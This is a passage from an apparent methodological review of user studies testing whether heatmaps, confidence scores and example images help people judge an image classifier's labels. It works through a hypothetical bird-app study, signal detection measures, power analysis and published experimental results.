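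Showing errors at their natural rate resembles real use but yields few answers about wrong labels. If the bird team shows each person 30 labels and one in ten is wrong, only three answers per person measure over-acceptance. A balanced set, with half the labels wrong, gives 15. I think it is better to show a balanced set, report acceptance of right and wrong labels separately, and then calculate accuracy for the error rate expected in use. This assumes that people would behave the same way at both error rates. Volunteers who see many wrong labels may become suspicious, so a second group that sees a natural mix is a useful check.

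### Which classifier

In Müller's sample, 42.6 per cent of the studies used a version of the convolutional network ResNet, 20.6 per cent used VGG, 13.2 per cent used Inception and 13.2 per cent used other models, while 14.7 per cent didn't say which model they used. Müller's breakdown has no separate category for vision transformers, so the sample offers little guidance on them. Schneider's study covers CLIP, a vision–language model, but it collected rankings of maps rather than decisions.

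Results from one classifier may not hold for another. Attribution methods built for transformers can produce maps unlike those of Grad-CAM on a ResNet. A more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain may be on pictures that people also find ambiguous. A vision–language model can produce a written explanation, so a study needs to separate the effect of the text from that of the map. If the bird team tests a ResNet and the app later moves to a transformer, the team should repeat at least a small version of the study.

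### Which participants

At least 61.8 per cent of the studies in Müller's review tested lay people, mostly through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Another 16.2 per cent gave no information about participants and presumably tested lay people too. Domain experts such as radiologists took part in 8.8 per cent and AI experts in 5.9 per cent.

Domain experts and AI experts bring different knowledge. An ornithologist can often judge the app's label without any map, while a machine-learning researcher may know that a Grad-CAM map is coarse and class-specific but be unable to tell two gulls apart. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet study with 11 such researchers, five of whom used Grad-CAM. Those five averaged 68.00 per cent, compared with 72.58 per cent for lay participants with Grad-CAM. This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help, because an average from five people is uncertain by about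 11 points either way.

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, examined 220 papers with user studies of all kinds of explanations. They point out that people with a background in computing respond differently to explanations and may already know what a saliency map is. A study meant to represent bird volunteers should therefore ask participants whether they have this background. Peters and Carman also found that 68.2 per cent of the papers drew conclusions that went beyond the population studied, such as claims about people or users in general. Among the quantitative studies, they found no evidence that those with broader conclusions had larger samples.

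### Practice, attention checks and exclusions

Participants need to understand the display to benefit from it. Nguyen and colleagues labelled each part of the screen and gave everyone five practice questions with feedback. Ten of the forty questions that followed were hidden attention checks, five with clearly right predictions and five with clearly wrong ones. They excluded anyone who missed even one check on ImageNet or more than two on the dog pictures.

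Colin and colleagues used a practice session and a quiz on the instructions. Their test sessions also repeated a training picture whose answer participants could still look up on the screen. A participant who fails that question almost certainly isn't paying attention. Misjudging a supposedly easy picture of a dog is weaker evidence of inattention, because the participant may not know dogs.

Strict checks can distort the comparison in a verification task. Someone who accepts every label fails all five checks with clearly wrong labels and is excluded. If heatmaps led some volunteers to accept every label, the exclusion rule would remove them and hide part of the harm. The bird team can limit this by using checks that don't depend on judging a bird, fixing the rule before collecting data and reporting how many people it excluded from each group. It should also repeat the analysis with everyone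 included.

### When participants can answer without the map

A volunteer who recognises a herring gull can judge the label "herring gull" from the photograph alone. If most participants can do this, the two groups will score about the same, however good the maps are.

Nguyen and colleagues asked participants before each question whether they knew the class. Participants shown only confidence scores said yes in about 80 per cent of ImageNet trials and 42 per cent of dog trials. On ImageNet, they scored 73.07 per cent on classes they knew and 69.89 per cent on the others. On dogs, the figures were almost equal (61.88 and 61.59 per cent). The gaps may be small because everyone first saw a definition and three example photographs of the predicted class. These make the task fairer, but they also supply information that a heatmap might otherwise have helped people find.

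In forward prediction, participants can score well from prior knowledge without understanding the classifier. If the bird app is right nine times in ten, participants who correctly name every bird will predict its output equally often. To prevent this, Colin and colleagues chose examples for their husky–wolf and fox experiments so that the classifier got half of them wrong, and naming the true animal scored only 50 per cent. They used kit foxes and red foxes because a ResNet50 confused that pair often enough to supply the errors.

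Unfamiliar classes are another remedy. For a third experiment, Colin and colleagues picked two plant families whose leaves people can't tell apart by shape, and Sixt and colleagues invented animals. Researchers can also hide the class names, as *HIVE* (2021) did by using generic labels.

Each remedy makes the study less like ordinary use. Balancing changes the share of errors, and an unfamiliar class removes the knowledge a birdwatcher would use to notice that a highlighted region makes no sense. Hidden labels force people to use the map even if they would ignore it at work. Studies with these changes are good tests of whether a map contains usable information. A separate test with real labels and typical users can then show whether people use it.

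### Separating discrimination from willingness to accept

In the bird study, heatmaps changed both how well people told right labels from wrong ones and how readily they accepted any label. Signal detection theory provides a measure for each. As in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), accepting a right label counts as a hit and accepting a wrong one as a false alarm. Heatmaps raised the hit rate $H$ from 80 to 90 per cent and the false-alarm rate $F$ from 45 to 60 per cent.

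The theory assumes that each label gives a person some impression of how right it looks. Right labels look more right on average, but the impressions vary and overlap. The person accepts a label when the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the average impressions for right and wrong labels, measured in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. The criterion, $c$, gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative value means that the person leans towards accepting. With $z$ as the function that turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve,

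$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr]$$

| Group | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without heatmaps | 0.84 | −0.13 | 0.97 | −0.36 |
| With heatmaps | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1.03 | −0.77 |

Sensitivity hardly changed with heatmaps, but people became much more willing to accept the classifier's labels. The theory predicts that an equally lenient group without heatmaps would have accepted 89 per cent of right labels and 61 per cent of wrong ones, almost exactly as the heatmap group did. Both the "gain" and the "loss" in accuracy therefore came mostly from leniency.

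The acceptance rates that Nguyen and colleagues published for ordinary images allow the same calculation. On ImageNet, adding Grad-CAM to confidence scores took $d'$ from about 1.34 to 1.47 and $c$ from −0.39 to −0.50, so people discriminated slightly better and became more lenient. On the dog pictures, extremal perturbation maps lowered $d'$ from about 0.47 to 0.35 and $c$ from −0.44 to −0.63. These values come from group averages, so they can't show how much individuals varied.

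Calculating the measures for each person fails when someone accepts all 15 right labels, because their hit rate is then 1 and $z(1)$ is infinite. A common correction, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials, which makes the rate 15.5/16, or 0.97.

*Beyond AI advice* finds in its model that leniency, or leaning towards acceptance, helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, and helps more as the person discriminates better. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best threshold depends on sensitivity, how common the signal is, and how good or bad each outcome is. If one label in ten is wrong, both mistakes are equally bad and $d'$ is near 1, the best $c$ is about −2.2, which means accepting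 nearly everything.

Heatmaps can raise accuracy and still do harm if one kind of error does more damage than the other. Out of 100 labels with 10 wrong, the group without heatmaps rejects 18 right labels and accepts 4.5 wrong ones, on average. The heatmap group rejects 9 right labels and accepts 6 wrong ones, which raises accuracy from 77.5 to 85 per cent. But if a false record in a bird survey does more than six times as much damage as a lost true one, the heatmaps do more harm than good.

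Measuring only how often people agree with the AI can't reveal any of this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. By that standard, the bird study's main result is close to zero.

### How many people and how many images

The bird team might want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise in accepted wrong labels from 45 to 60 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If every answer were independent, each group would need

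$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.45 \times 0.55 + 0.60 \times 0.40)}{(0.60 - 0.45)^2} \approx 170$$

answers about wrong labels. At 15 wrong labels per person, that is 12 people per group.

But the answers aren't independent. Trusting volunteers accept more wrong labels than suspicious ones, so fifteen answers from one person carry less information than fifteen from different people. The usual adjustment multiplies $n$ by $1 + (m - 1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of answers per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. With $m = 15$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the factor is 2.4, which raises the requirement to 408 answers, or 28 people per group.

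The value of $\rho$ should come from a pilot study that uses the same outcome. Among the ImageNet participants who saw only confidence scores, accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.25 points between people. If everyone were equally good, chance alone would produce about 8.2 points with 30 questions each. That suggests almost no clustering in accuracy, but acceptance of wrong labels may cluster much more. A lenient person does better on right labels and worse on wrong ones, and these effects mostly cancel out in the accuracy score.

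Answers about the same image also tend to be correlated, because a heatmap might help with one wrongly labelled gull and mislead everyone about another. If the heatmap's effect varies between images with a standard deviation of 20 points, and all participants see the same 15 wrongly labelled images, the chance of detecting the average effect on new images falls from 80 per cent to a little over 50 per cent. Recruiting more people can't fully make up for having so few images. Drawing each person's 15 images from a pool of 150 brings the chance back to almost 80 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues spread their trials over 450 images per dataset in this way.

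A mixed-effects model handles both kinds of clustering at once. For the bird study it could be

$$z\bigl(P(\text{accept})\bigr) = a + b\,R + h\,M + k\,R M + u_{\text{person}} + v_{\text{image}}$$

where $R$ is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, and $M$ is 1 if the person sees a heatmap. The terms $u$ and $v$ let people and images differ in how much acceptance they produce. Further terms can let the effect of the heatmap vary between images, which the previous paragraph's problem calls for. Leaving the clustering terms aside, the example gives $a = -0.13$, $b = 0.97$, $h = 0.38$ and $k = 0.06$. The value of $b$ is the sensitivity without heatmaps and $k$ is the change in sensitivity that heatmaps bring, so $k$ answers the team's question.

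An analysis can easily leave out $k$. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) used mixed-effects logistic regression to test the main effects of AI assistance, with the AI's correctness as a covariate. This model accounts for people accepting right advice more often than wrong advice, but without an interaction term like $RM$, it can't show whether the assistance affects the two differently.

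The sample size needed varies from study to study. The same 2025 paper planned for 187 to 286 people, depending on the test. In *OpenHEXAI* (2024), a power analysis of the same accuracy comparison gave 154 participants for one dataset and 22,395 for another. Detecting the bird study's 2.5-point difference in accuracy (67.5 against 65 per cent) would require about 190 people per group, even if their answers were independent.

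Of the 126 purely quantitative papers that Peters and Carman examined, 88.1 per cent reported no power analysis. Müller counted 52.9 per cent of heatmap studies as reporting a statistical analysis, but some of these only said in words whether a difference was significant.

### Many comparisons

If the bird team tested seven kinds of map against the group without maps, each at the 5 per cent level, it would have about a 30 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if no map had any effect (treating the tests as independent). The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so a result would count as significant only if its p-value was below 0.007. Colin and colleagues used Tukey's test, which adjusts for comparing all pairs of groups. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad still beat the no-explanation baseline in their husky–wolf experiment.

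Nguyen and colleagues compared five displays on each dataset, which makes ten pairs. A Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons would set the significance threshold at 0.005, but they report their significant ImageNet differences only as p < 0.035. I would treat those differences as promising but in need of replication. Choosing one main comparison and one main outcome in advance avoids much of this problem. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) also recommends naming the exact variant of each test and saying how the researchers checked its assumptions.

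### When a difference isn't significant

A non-significant result may still be compatible with a useful effect. Colin and colleagues found no significant difference between conditions in their fox experiment and concluded that none of the attribution methods was useful there. Averaged over the three sessions, participants predicted the classifier correctly about 60 per cent of the time, whether they had trained without maps or with gradient saliency. But each group had about 30 people answering 21 questions, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference extends at least 5 points either way. The experiment makes a large benefit from gradient saliency unlikely, but it can't exclude a gain of 3 or 4 points.

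To argue that an effect is negligible, researchers need to say how small "negligible" is and show that the data exclude anything larger. An equivalence test does this. In the usual version, the 90 per cent confidence interval must lie entirely inside the chosen margin. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), a study of story writing, used a Bayesian variant that treated differences within 0.5 similarity points as practically equivalent. It also calculated afterwards that it had 55.4 per cent power to detect the effects it observed, but such a calculation is a poor substitute for an equivalence test because it largely restates the p-value.

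The bird team might decide that a change in $d'$ of less than 0.2 is too small to matter. For someone with no leaning either way, 0.2 corresponds to about 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on a balanced set. With 28 people per group, the observed change of 0.06 has a 90 per cent interval of roughly −0.17 to 0.29. This extends above 0.2, so the team can't claim either that heatmaps improved discrimination or that they made no difference to it. The team would need about 175 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of establishing equivalence, and more if people differ in their true sensitivity. The 95 per cent interval for the change in $c$ is about −0.55 to −0.27, so even the small study shows that heatmaps made people more willing to accept the app's labels.

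## Choosing the comparison: no explanation, confidence scores, control heatmaps or example images

Researchers can measure a difference precisely and still credit it to the wrong cause. In the bird study, both groups saw the app's label but only one saw heatmaps, so the difference between them came from the heatmaps. If the other group had seen only photographs, the difference would also have included whatever volunteers gained from knowing the app's answer, even with a larger sample.

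### What each comparison isolates

Suppose the bird team changes the task and asks volunteers to pick a gull's species from a list of ten. Each group gets a different amount of help. The results in this table are invented.

| What the volunteers see | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (pure guessing) | 10% |
| Photograph only | 55% |
| Photograph and the app's label | 74% |
| Photograph, label and confidence score | 78% |
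| Photograph, label, score and control heatmap | 79% |
| Photograph, label, score and real heatmap | 80% |
| Photograph, label, score and example images | 81% |
| No volunteers: the app's label is final | 82% |

Accuracy was 55 per cent in the "photograph only" group and 80 per cent in the real heatmap group. Of that 25-point difference, 19 points come from the label, 4 from the confidence score, 1 from seeing any plausible coloured patch and 1 from what the heatmap shows about the classifier. If the team had run only those two groups, it could have credited heatmaps with the whole difference. The volunteers with heatmaps would also have been more accurate if they had copied the app's answer every time.

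This mistake occurs in published work. Müller excluded several target-detection studies from the review because their designs didn't separate the benefit of the map from the benefit of the AI. Müller also cites a 2022 review by Schemmer and colleagues, covering many kinds of explanation, which found that people given AI output with explanations did better than unaided people, but found no benefit over people given the output alone. Comparing people who have the full system with people working alone can still help someone decide whether to adopt the system, but it can't show whether the system needs heatmaps.

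Random guessing is the weakest comparison. In a verification task with half the labels wrong, it scores 50 per cent, and anyone who recognises the objects will beat that without looking at the heatmap. Even so, among the studies that compared heatmap users with random guessing, Müller found none in which the users did better than guessing in every condition.

To compare people with the AI alone, researchers need both to do the same task. This is simple when the task is to name a species. In a verification task, the classifier outputs a label but not whether that label is right, so researchers have to supply a rule. They can accept every label as correct, or only labels whose confidence score is above some threshold. The threshold rule is usually harder for people to outperform.

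Confidence scores matter as a comparison because they require no extra computation and often indicate which labels are doubtful. If only the heatmap group sees the score, any advantage it has could come from the heatmap or the score, so both groups should see the score. Adding heatmaps to scores has helped in some of the studies Müller reviewed, made no difference in others and done harm in one. Müller also reports an experiment by Cau and colleagues (2023) in which scores, but not heatmaps, helped people adjust their agreement with the AI to how certain it was.

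A heatmap may help people simply because it points to the main object or makes them look for longer. A control heatmap ideally keeps those effects and removes only the information about the classifier. A map from an object detector still points to the object, but randomly placed patches don't. If a saliency heatmap helps more than random patches, the reason may therefore be only that it shows people where the object is.

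Control heatmaps can also worsen people's performance, which makes the real heatmap look good by comparison. Müller notes that in Colin and colleagues' forward prediction experiments, people who saw a control map of generally eye-catching regions did worse than people who saw no map. Comparing real heatmaps only with that control would have overstated their benefit, so a study needs both the control and a no-explanation baseline.

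Example images carry information about the classifier or its training data, so they are an alternative to heatmaps rather than a baseline in the same sense. They would take up the same space on the screen and the same few seconds of the viewer's attention.

### Five displays and a threshold rule

The 2021 verification experiment by Nguyen and colleagues included most of these comparisons. The classifier was ResNet-34, a convolutional network that labels 73.31 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly. Of the 320 lay participants, 161 judged its labels for ImageNet pictures and 159 for pictures from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. Each person used only one type of display and gave 30 scored answers, and each display had at least 30 users per dataset.

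All five groups saw the photograph, the predicted label and the confidence score. One group saw nothing else. Three groups also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM, extremal perturbation or PoolNet, a program that finds the most conspicuous object in a picture. PoolNet does not use the classifier, so its heatmap served as the control. The fifth group also saw three nearest neighbours, the training photographs of the predicted class that most resembled the input according to the network's last convolutional layer. Nguyen and colleagues had also piloted gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but dropped them because the maps looked too noisy to be useful. The Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation heatmaps in the main study were therefore among the more promising ones.

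For each dataset, Nguyen and colleagues used 150 correctly labelled photographs, 150 wrongly labelled ones and 150 adversarial images, all of them wrongly labelled. They sorted the natural photographs into easy, medium and hard by how well the confidence score matched whether the label was right. Easy photographs had a right label with a score of at least 0.8 or a wrong label with a score below 0.3. Hard photographs had a right label with a score below 0.3 or a wrong label with a score of at least 0.8. Medium photographs had scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

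The table gives average accuracy over all images, followed by the results for natural photographs alone.

| Display | ImageNet: all images | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: all images | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 85.6% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 89.1% | 59.4% | 60.6% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
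| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 86.7% | 60.3% | 56.7% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Control heatmap | 72.1% | 83.8% | 60.4% | 61.7% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 89.3% | 63.3% | 57.2% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On ImageNet, showing Grad-CAM alongside the confidence score improved results very little over the score alone, while showing nearest neighbours improved them by 3.6 points. On dog images, no display beat the confidence score alone. Nearest neighbours and extremal perturbation did significantly worse than both the score alone and the control heatmap.

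I find the control heatmap's results the hardest to reconcile with the usual hopes for heatmaps. On ImageNet it came within two points of both real maps, and the differences among the three weren't significant. On dogs it did better than both. These averages give no evidence that the information about the classifier helped people. The control wasn't perfectly matched, though. Its users rejected more dog labels than anyone else, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to poor-quality maps, and rejecting labels improves scores when two-thirds of them are wrong.

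Everyone saw three random photographs of the predicted class before each question, so even the "confidence score only" group had some examples. The 3.6 points are therefore the gain from adding three similar photographs to three random ones. Everyone also saw the confidence score, so the experiment can't show what a heatmap adds to a label alone.

### Results that favour heatmaps

The same experiment also had a much better result for heatmaps. After the reweighting to real image frequencies, people scored 84.8 per cent on ImageNet with the confidence score and 88.8 per cent with Grad-CAM added, while the AI alone scored 80.8 per cent.

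Both sets of results can be true because Grad-CAM helped mainly with images that the classifier labelled correctly and confidently. People with Grad-CAM accepted 98.0 per cent of these labels, against 92.2 per cent with the score alone. They were no better at rejecting wrong labels overall. Confident, correct labels made up one-ninth of the experiment, but the published accuracies imply that they make up roughly two-thirds of the reweighted set. There, the 5.8-point gain on these labels adds almost 4 points to overall accuracy, which is nearly the whole improvement. Someone using this classifier every day might well make fewer mistakes with Grad-CAM because they would reject fewer correct labels, but still accept as many wrong ones.

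Some of that benefit comes even from a heatmap that isn't based on the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues report that people did 6 to 8 points better than the AI alone with any of the three heatmaps, including the control, and 4 points better with only the confidence score. The control therefore provided about half of Grad-CAM's 4-point advantage over the score. Nearest neighbours also gave a gain of about 4 points.

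The figure for the AI alone, 80.8 per cent, comes from a rule that accepts an ImageNet label if its confidence score is at least 0.55. Accepting practically every label would score 73.4 per cent, so the rule gains about 7 points without involving a person. But the rule's score isn't directly comparable with the reweighted figures for people, because it covers the whole validation set and they cover only the easy, medium and hard bands, which leave out about a fifth of the pictures.

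The rule would do better on the pictures that people judged. It gets every easy picture right and every hard one wrong, because Nguyen and colleagues defined the bands that way. Easy pictures make up 75.2 per cent of the reweighted set and medium ones 17.3 per cent. If the rule got half of the medium pictures right, it would score about 84 per cent. People with only the confidence score would then be roughly level with the AI, and Grad-CAM's lead would be about 5 points instead of 8.

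Reweighting changes the ranking on dogs too. Nearest neighbours went from nearly the worst display over all images to the best, at 82.9 per cent. The rule scored 81.1 per cent on the full set, and people scored below that with every other display. The reason is again that people accepted more of the easy, correct labels, 97.5 per cent with neighbours compared with 86.7 per cent with the score alone. The same adjustment would raise the rule's score to about 84 per cent, so it is doubtful that even people shown neighbours did better than the AI.

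For adversarial images, Nguyen and colleagues assumed that the AI alone would be 0 per cent accurate, since every label was wrong. This understates its accuracy on a verification task, because a third of the adversarial images had confidence scores below 0.3 and the threshold rule would have correctly rejected them all. People still rejected a larger share than the threshold rule would have. On ImageNet, people shown nearest neighbours rejected 75.1 per cent of the adversarial images, about 4 points more than people shown only the confidence score. On dogs, the score alone worked best. The published averages imply that people rejected about 68 per cent of adversarial dog images with the score alone, 65 per cent with Grad-CAM and 58 per cent with nearest neighbours.

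### The eleven experts

Eleven machine-learning researchers also did the ImageNet task. The six who used nearest neighbours averaged 76.7 per cent, and the five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0 per cent.

The 8.7-point difference is in the same direction as the lay result, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −2 to 19 points. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Nguyen and colleagues recruited people familiar with attribution methods for one display and those familiar with nearest-neighbour algorithms for the other. No expert used the confidence score alone. The result therefore can't show whether Grad-CAM hurt the experts, neighbours helped them, or neither.

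### When examples help and when they mislead

One adversarial picture in the study showed a bee-eater that the classifier had labelled "lorikeet", with a confidence score of 0.20. The heatmaps mostly covered the bird, as they would have for a correct label. The nearest neighbours were photographs of lorikeets, which have a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture lacked. A viewer who knew neither species could see that the birds didn't match.

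Examples can also confirm a label that looks doubtful. Another picture showed partly hidden African hunting dogs, and only people who were shown nearest neighbours correctly accepted the label, because the neighbours included close-ups of the animals.

Example images can persuade people to accept a wrong label, because the search returns the members of the predicted class that look most like the input. Users don't see how different the rest of the class may be. If the classifier labels a Gordon setter as a mountain dog, the search will pick the mountain dogs that look most like that setter. Most lay people can't see the remaining differences, and on dogs the neighbour group rejected only 33.0 per cent of wrong labels, compared with 41.7 per cent for the group shown the score alone.

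Showing people similar images can change what they see in the original picture. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label photographs as baseball or not. The classifier combined a pretrained convolutional network with a random forest (a collection of decision trees). After a first block of 20 photographs, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours in the classifier's feature space, whatever their class. In the last block, this group predicted 14.3 of the 20 outputs correctly, compared with 12.8 for the group without neighbours. The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs, so participants could have scored 14 by identifying each photograph correctly and assuming that the classifier would too.

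Participants also said whether they thought the photograph showed baseball. They were right about 98 per cent of the time without neighbours and 92 to 93 per cent of the time with them. The people shown neighbours had scored 98.9 per cent before the neighbours appeared. Glasgow and colleagues had deliberately chosen photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so the drop would probably be smaller with ordinary pictures. The drop is still a reason to record people's own judgement of the image, even in a study mainly about the classifier.

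Müller concludes that heatmaps usually did worse than other kinds of explanation, but describes two exceptions. In Cau and colleagues' experiment, people were more accurate with heatmaps than with examples when the AI gave a wrong answer with high certainty. In a 2021 study by Yang and colleagues, heatmaps were better when the AI was wrong about familiar images, while examples were better when it was right about unfamiliar ones.

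The exceptions make sense. A classifier that is confidently wrong was often trained on images of the wrong class that closely resemble the input, and a search for neighbours would return those images. A heatmap doesn't add that false evidence. On familiar images, viewers already know what the class looks like, so photographs of it tell them little new.

### Showing which parts match

An example image does not show the viewer which details matter. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built two classifiers that compare images detail by detail, and displayed the matches. Each classifier starts with the 50 training photographs most similar to the input. It divides each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, pairs patches of the input with patches of each photograph, and re-ranks the photographs by their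 five best pairs. The label is the most common class among the top 20.

The viewer sees up to five photographs of that class, with boxes around the patches that matched. These matches determined the label, whereas the neighbours in the 2021 experiment came from a search run after the classifier had decided. The EMD-Corr classifier pairs patches by comparing every patch with every other and looking for the best overall assignment, while the CHM-Corr classifier uses a separate network trained to find matching points.

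The study analysed data from 709 lay participants, about 60 for each display on each dataset. They did a verification task on ImageNet or on CUB, a collection of images of 200 bird species. Two of the displays were versions of the patch displays with the boxes hidden.

| Display | ImageNet accuracy | Bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50: label and confidence score only | 81.6% | 65.5% |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier: example images | 75.8% | 64.8% |
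| EMD-Corr: examples, boxes hidden | 77.7% | 64.1% |
| EMD-Corr: examples with boxes | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| CHM-Corr: examples, boxes hidden | 77.6% | 65.7% |
| CHM-Corr: examples with boxes | 77.2% | 69.7% |

The cleanest comparison is between boxes and hidden boxes, because the classifier and the type of example stay the same. Showing the boxes added 3.5 points for EMD-Corr and 4.0 for CHM-Corr on birds, both significant, but made no significant difference on ImageNet. This fits the idea that people can recognise everyday objects such as toasters unaided, but need help finding the relevant detail when classes differ in small ways.

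The top row is harder to interpret because each classifier in the 2022 study came with its own images and its own mistakes, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. On ImageNet, people who saw no explanation did best, which seems to contradict the 2021 finding that neighbours help, but ResNet-50's mistakes may have been easier to spot. The 2021 experiment is the better guide to the effect of the display because all five groups judged the same classifier's predictions.

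On birds, people shown CHM-Corr's boxes rejected 53 per cent of wrong labels, compared with 41 per cent for people shown ResNet-50's labels with no explanation and 33 per cent for people shown the nearest-neighbour classifier's plain neighbours. They accepted 86, 90 and about 96 per cent of right labels, respectively. In signal detection terms, sensitivity was about 1.17 with the boxes, 1.05 with no explanation and 1.35 with plain neighbours, and the criterion was −0.50, −0.75 and −1.11. The neighbour group had the lowest accuracy of the three because it accepted labels so readily, but it was no worse at telling right labels from wrong ones, at least for that classifier's mistakes.

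Nguyen and colleagues also let the classifier decide the cases it was confident about and had people judge only the rest. With ResNet-50 and no explanation, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 86.1 per cent for the AI alone to 88.6 per cent. On birds it made almost no difference (87.4 against 87.5 per cent). A team considering heatmaps to raise overall accuracy should probably test this simpler arrangement as well.

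### Neighbours from several classes

Even with boxes, all the examples come from the class the classifier has already chosen. A viewer who sees five Caspian terns that look like the bird in the picture may not know that elegant terns look like it too. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore showed one neighbour from each of the five most probable classes.

The study used CUB bird images and 60 lay people from the researchers' institution. Of these, 33 saw five neighbours from the top class and 27 saw neighbours from five classes. The classifier, a ResNet-50 whose labels a second network had re-ranked, was 88.59 per cent accurate, but half of the 600 images shown had wrong labels. Participants were 54.55 per cent accurate with neighbours from the top class and 64.58 per cent accurate with neighbours from five classes.

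People with the five-class display rejected 49.3 per cent of wrong labels, up from 22.3 per cent, but accepted only 79.8 per cent of right ones, down from 91.0 per cent. Part of the change is a greater tendency to reject any label, right or wrong. The rest is a better ability to tell right labels from wrong ones, since these rates correspond to a rise in sensitivity from about 0.58 to 0.82.

However, the improvement in accuracy depends on the balanced set. At the classifier's real error rate of 11.4 per cent, participants who behaved the same way would be about 83 per cent accurate with neighbours from the top class and 76 per cent accurate with neighbours from five classes. Accepting every label would be 88.6 per cent accurate. For every 100 labels, the five-class display would lead to about 3 fewer wrong acceptances than the top-class display, but about 10 more wrong rejections. That may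 be worthwhile where a false record would do serious harm, but not elsewhere.

### Letting people steer the classifier

All the displays so far are fixed. If a volunteer suspects that the classifier has ignored a gull's bill, neither a heatmap nor an example can show what label the classifier would give if it used the bill. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...*, let people test this. Their tool displays the 7 by 7 grid used by CHM-Corr, lets the user choose which patches the classifier should compare, and then shows a new label with new matches. In one example, the classifier labelled a cardinal as a summer tanager when it used only patches of the body, but labelled it correctly once the user added the beak.

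Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether the *original* label for a CUB bird was right. Their accuracy averaged 72.68 per cent with the fixed patch display and 73.57 per cent with the interactive one. The difference wasn't significant, but results varied enough between sessions that the interactive display could still improve accuracy by about 6 points. It didn't help people catch errors either. They rejected 59.4 per cent of wrong labels with the interactive display and 60.1 per cent with the fixed one.

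The breakdown by outcome suggests why. When the original label was wrong, people correctly rejected it 65.4 per cent of the time if moving the classifier's attention changed it to the right one, but only 52.6 per cent of the time if it stayed the same. When the original label was right, they accepted it 90.8 per cent of the time if it stayed the same and 75.2 per cent if it changed to a wrong one. People seem to have taken a stable label as a sign of a correct one, but a classifier can keep giving the same wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues add that most CUB birds are large and well centred, so the classifier's attention was usually in a sensible place already. Moving it might be more useful in cluttered scenes.

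None of the three later studies by this research group included an ordinary heatmap, so they show how to improve example-based explanations but not how much better than Grad-CAM the improved versions would be. The 2026 rating studies by Bhusal and colleagues and by Schneider don't measure this either, because they compared heatmaps only with other heatmaps. A direct test would give every group the same predictions and confidence scores, plus either a real heatmap, a control heatmap, neighbours from the top class or neighbours from several classes.

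## Judging whether a prediction is correct

In most of those comparisons, people had to accept or reject a label the classifier had already chosen. This verification task is the most direct test of whether heatmaps help people spot the classifier's mistakes, and it has produced some of the most discouraging results for heatmaps.

### What participants see

The first screens introduce the classifier and explain the task. Nguyen and colleagues called their AI "Sam". They restricted the devices people could use so that display resolution wouldn't affect the answers. The next screen explains the heatmap. In *HIVE*, a set of experiments on four kinds of visual explanation, Kim, Meister and colleagues wrote "previously-seen photos" instead of "training set". They also showed one explanation of a correct prediction and one of an incorrect prediction, and let participants reopen the instructions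 at any time.

The scored questions begin after some practice. In the bird study, a volunteer would see a photograph of a gull, the label "herring gull", the confidence score of 0.71 and the heatmap, and then say whether the label is correct. The next photograph would follow without feedback, because feedback would teach volunteers how often the app makes mistakes. The last screens usually ask for ratings.

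### Why a wrong label can look right

Suppose the bird is really a ring-billed gull and the heatmap highlights its bill. A birdwatcher would look at the bill too, so the volunteer may conclude that the app's prediction is correct. But the app can use the relevant part of the image and still misidentify the bird. Müller cites a 2021 study by Ray and colleagues in which people expected an AI to be correct when its heatmap highlighted relevant regions.

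How much a sensible map should reassure the volunteer depends on how often wrong labels have sensible maps too:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{map})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{map})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{map}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{map}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

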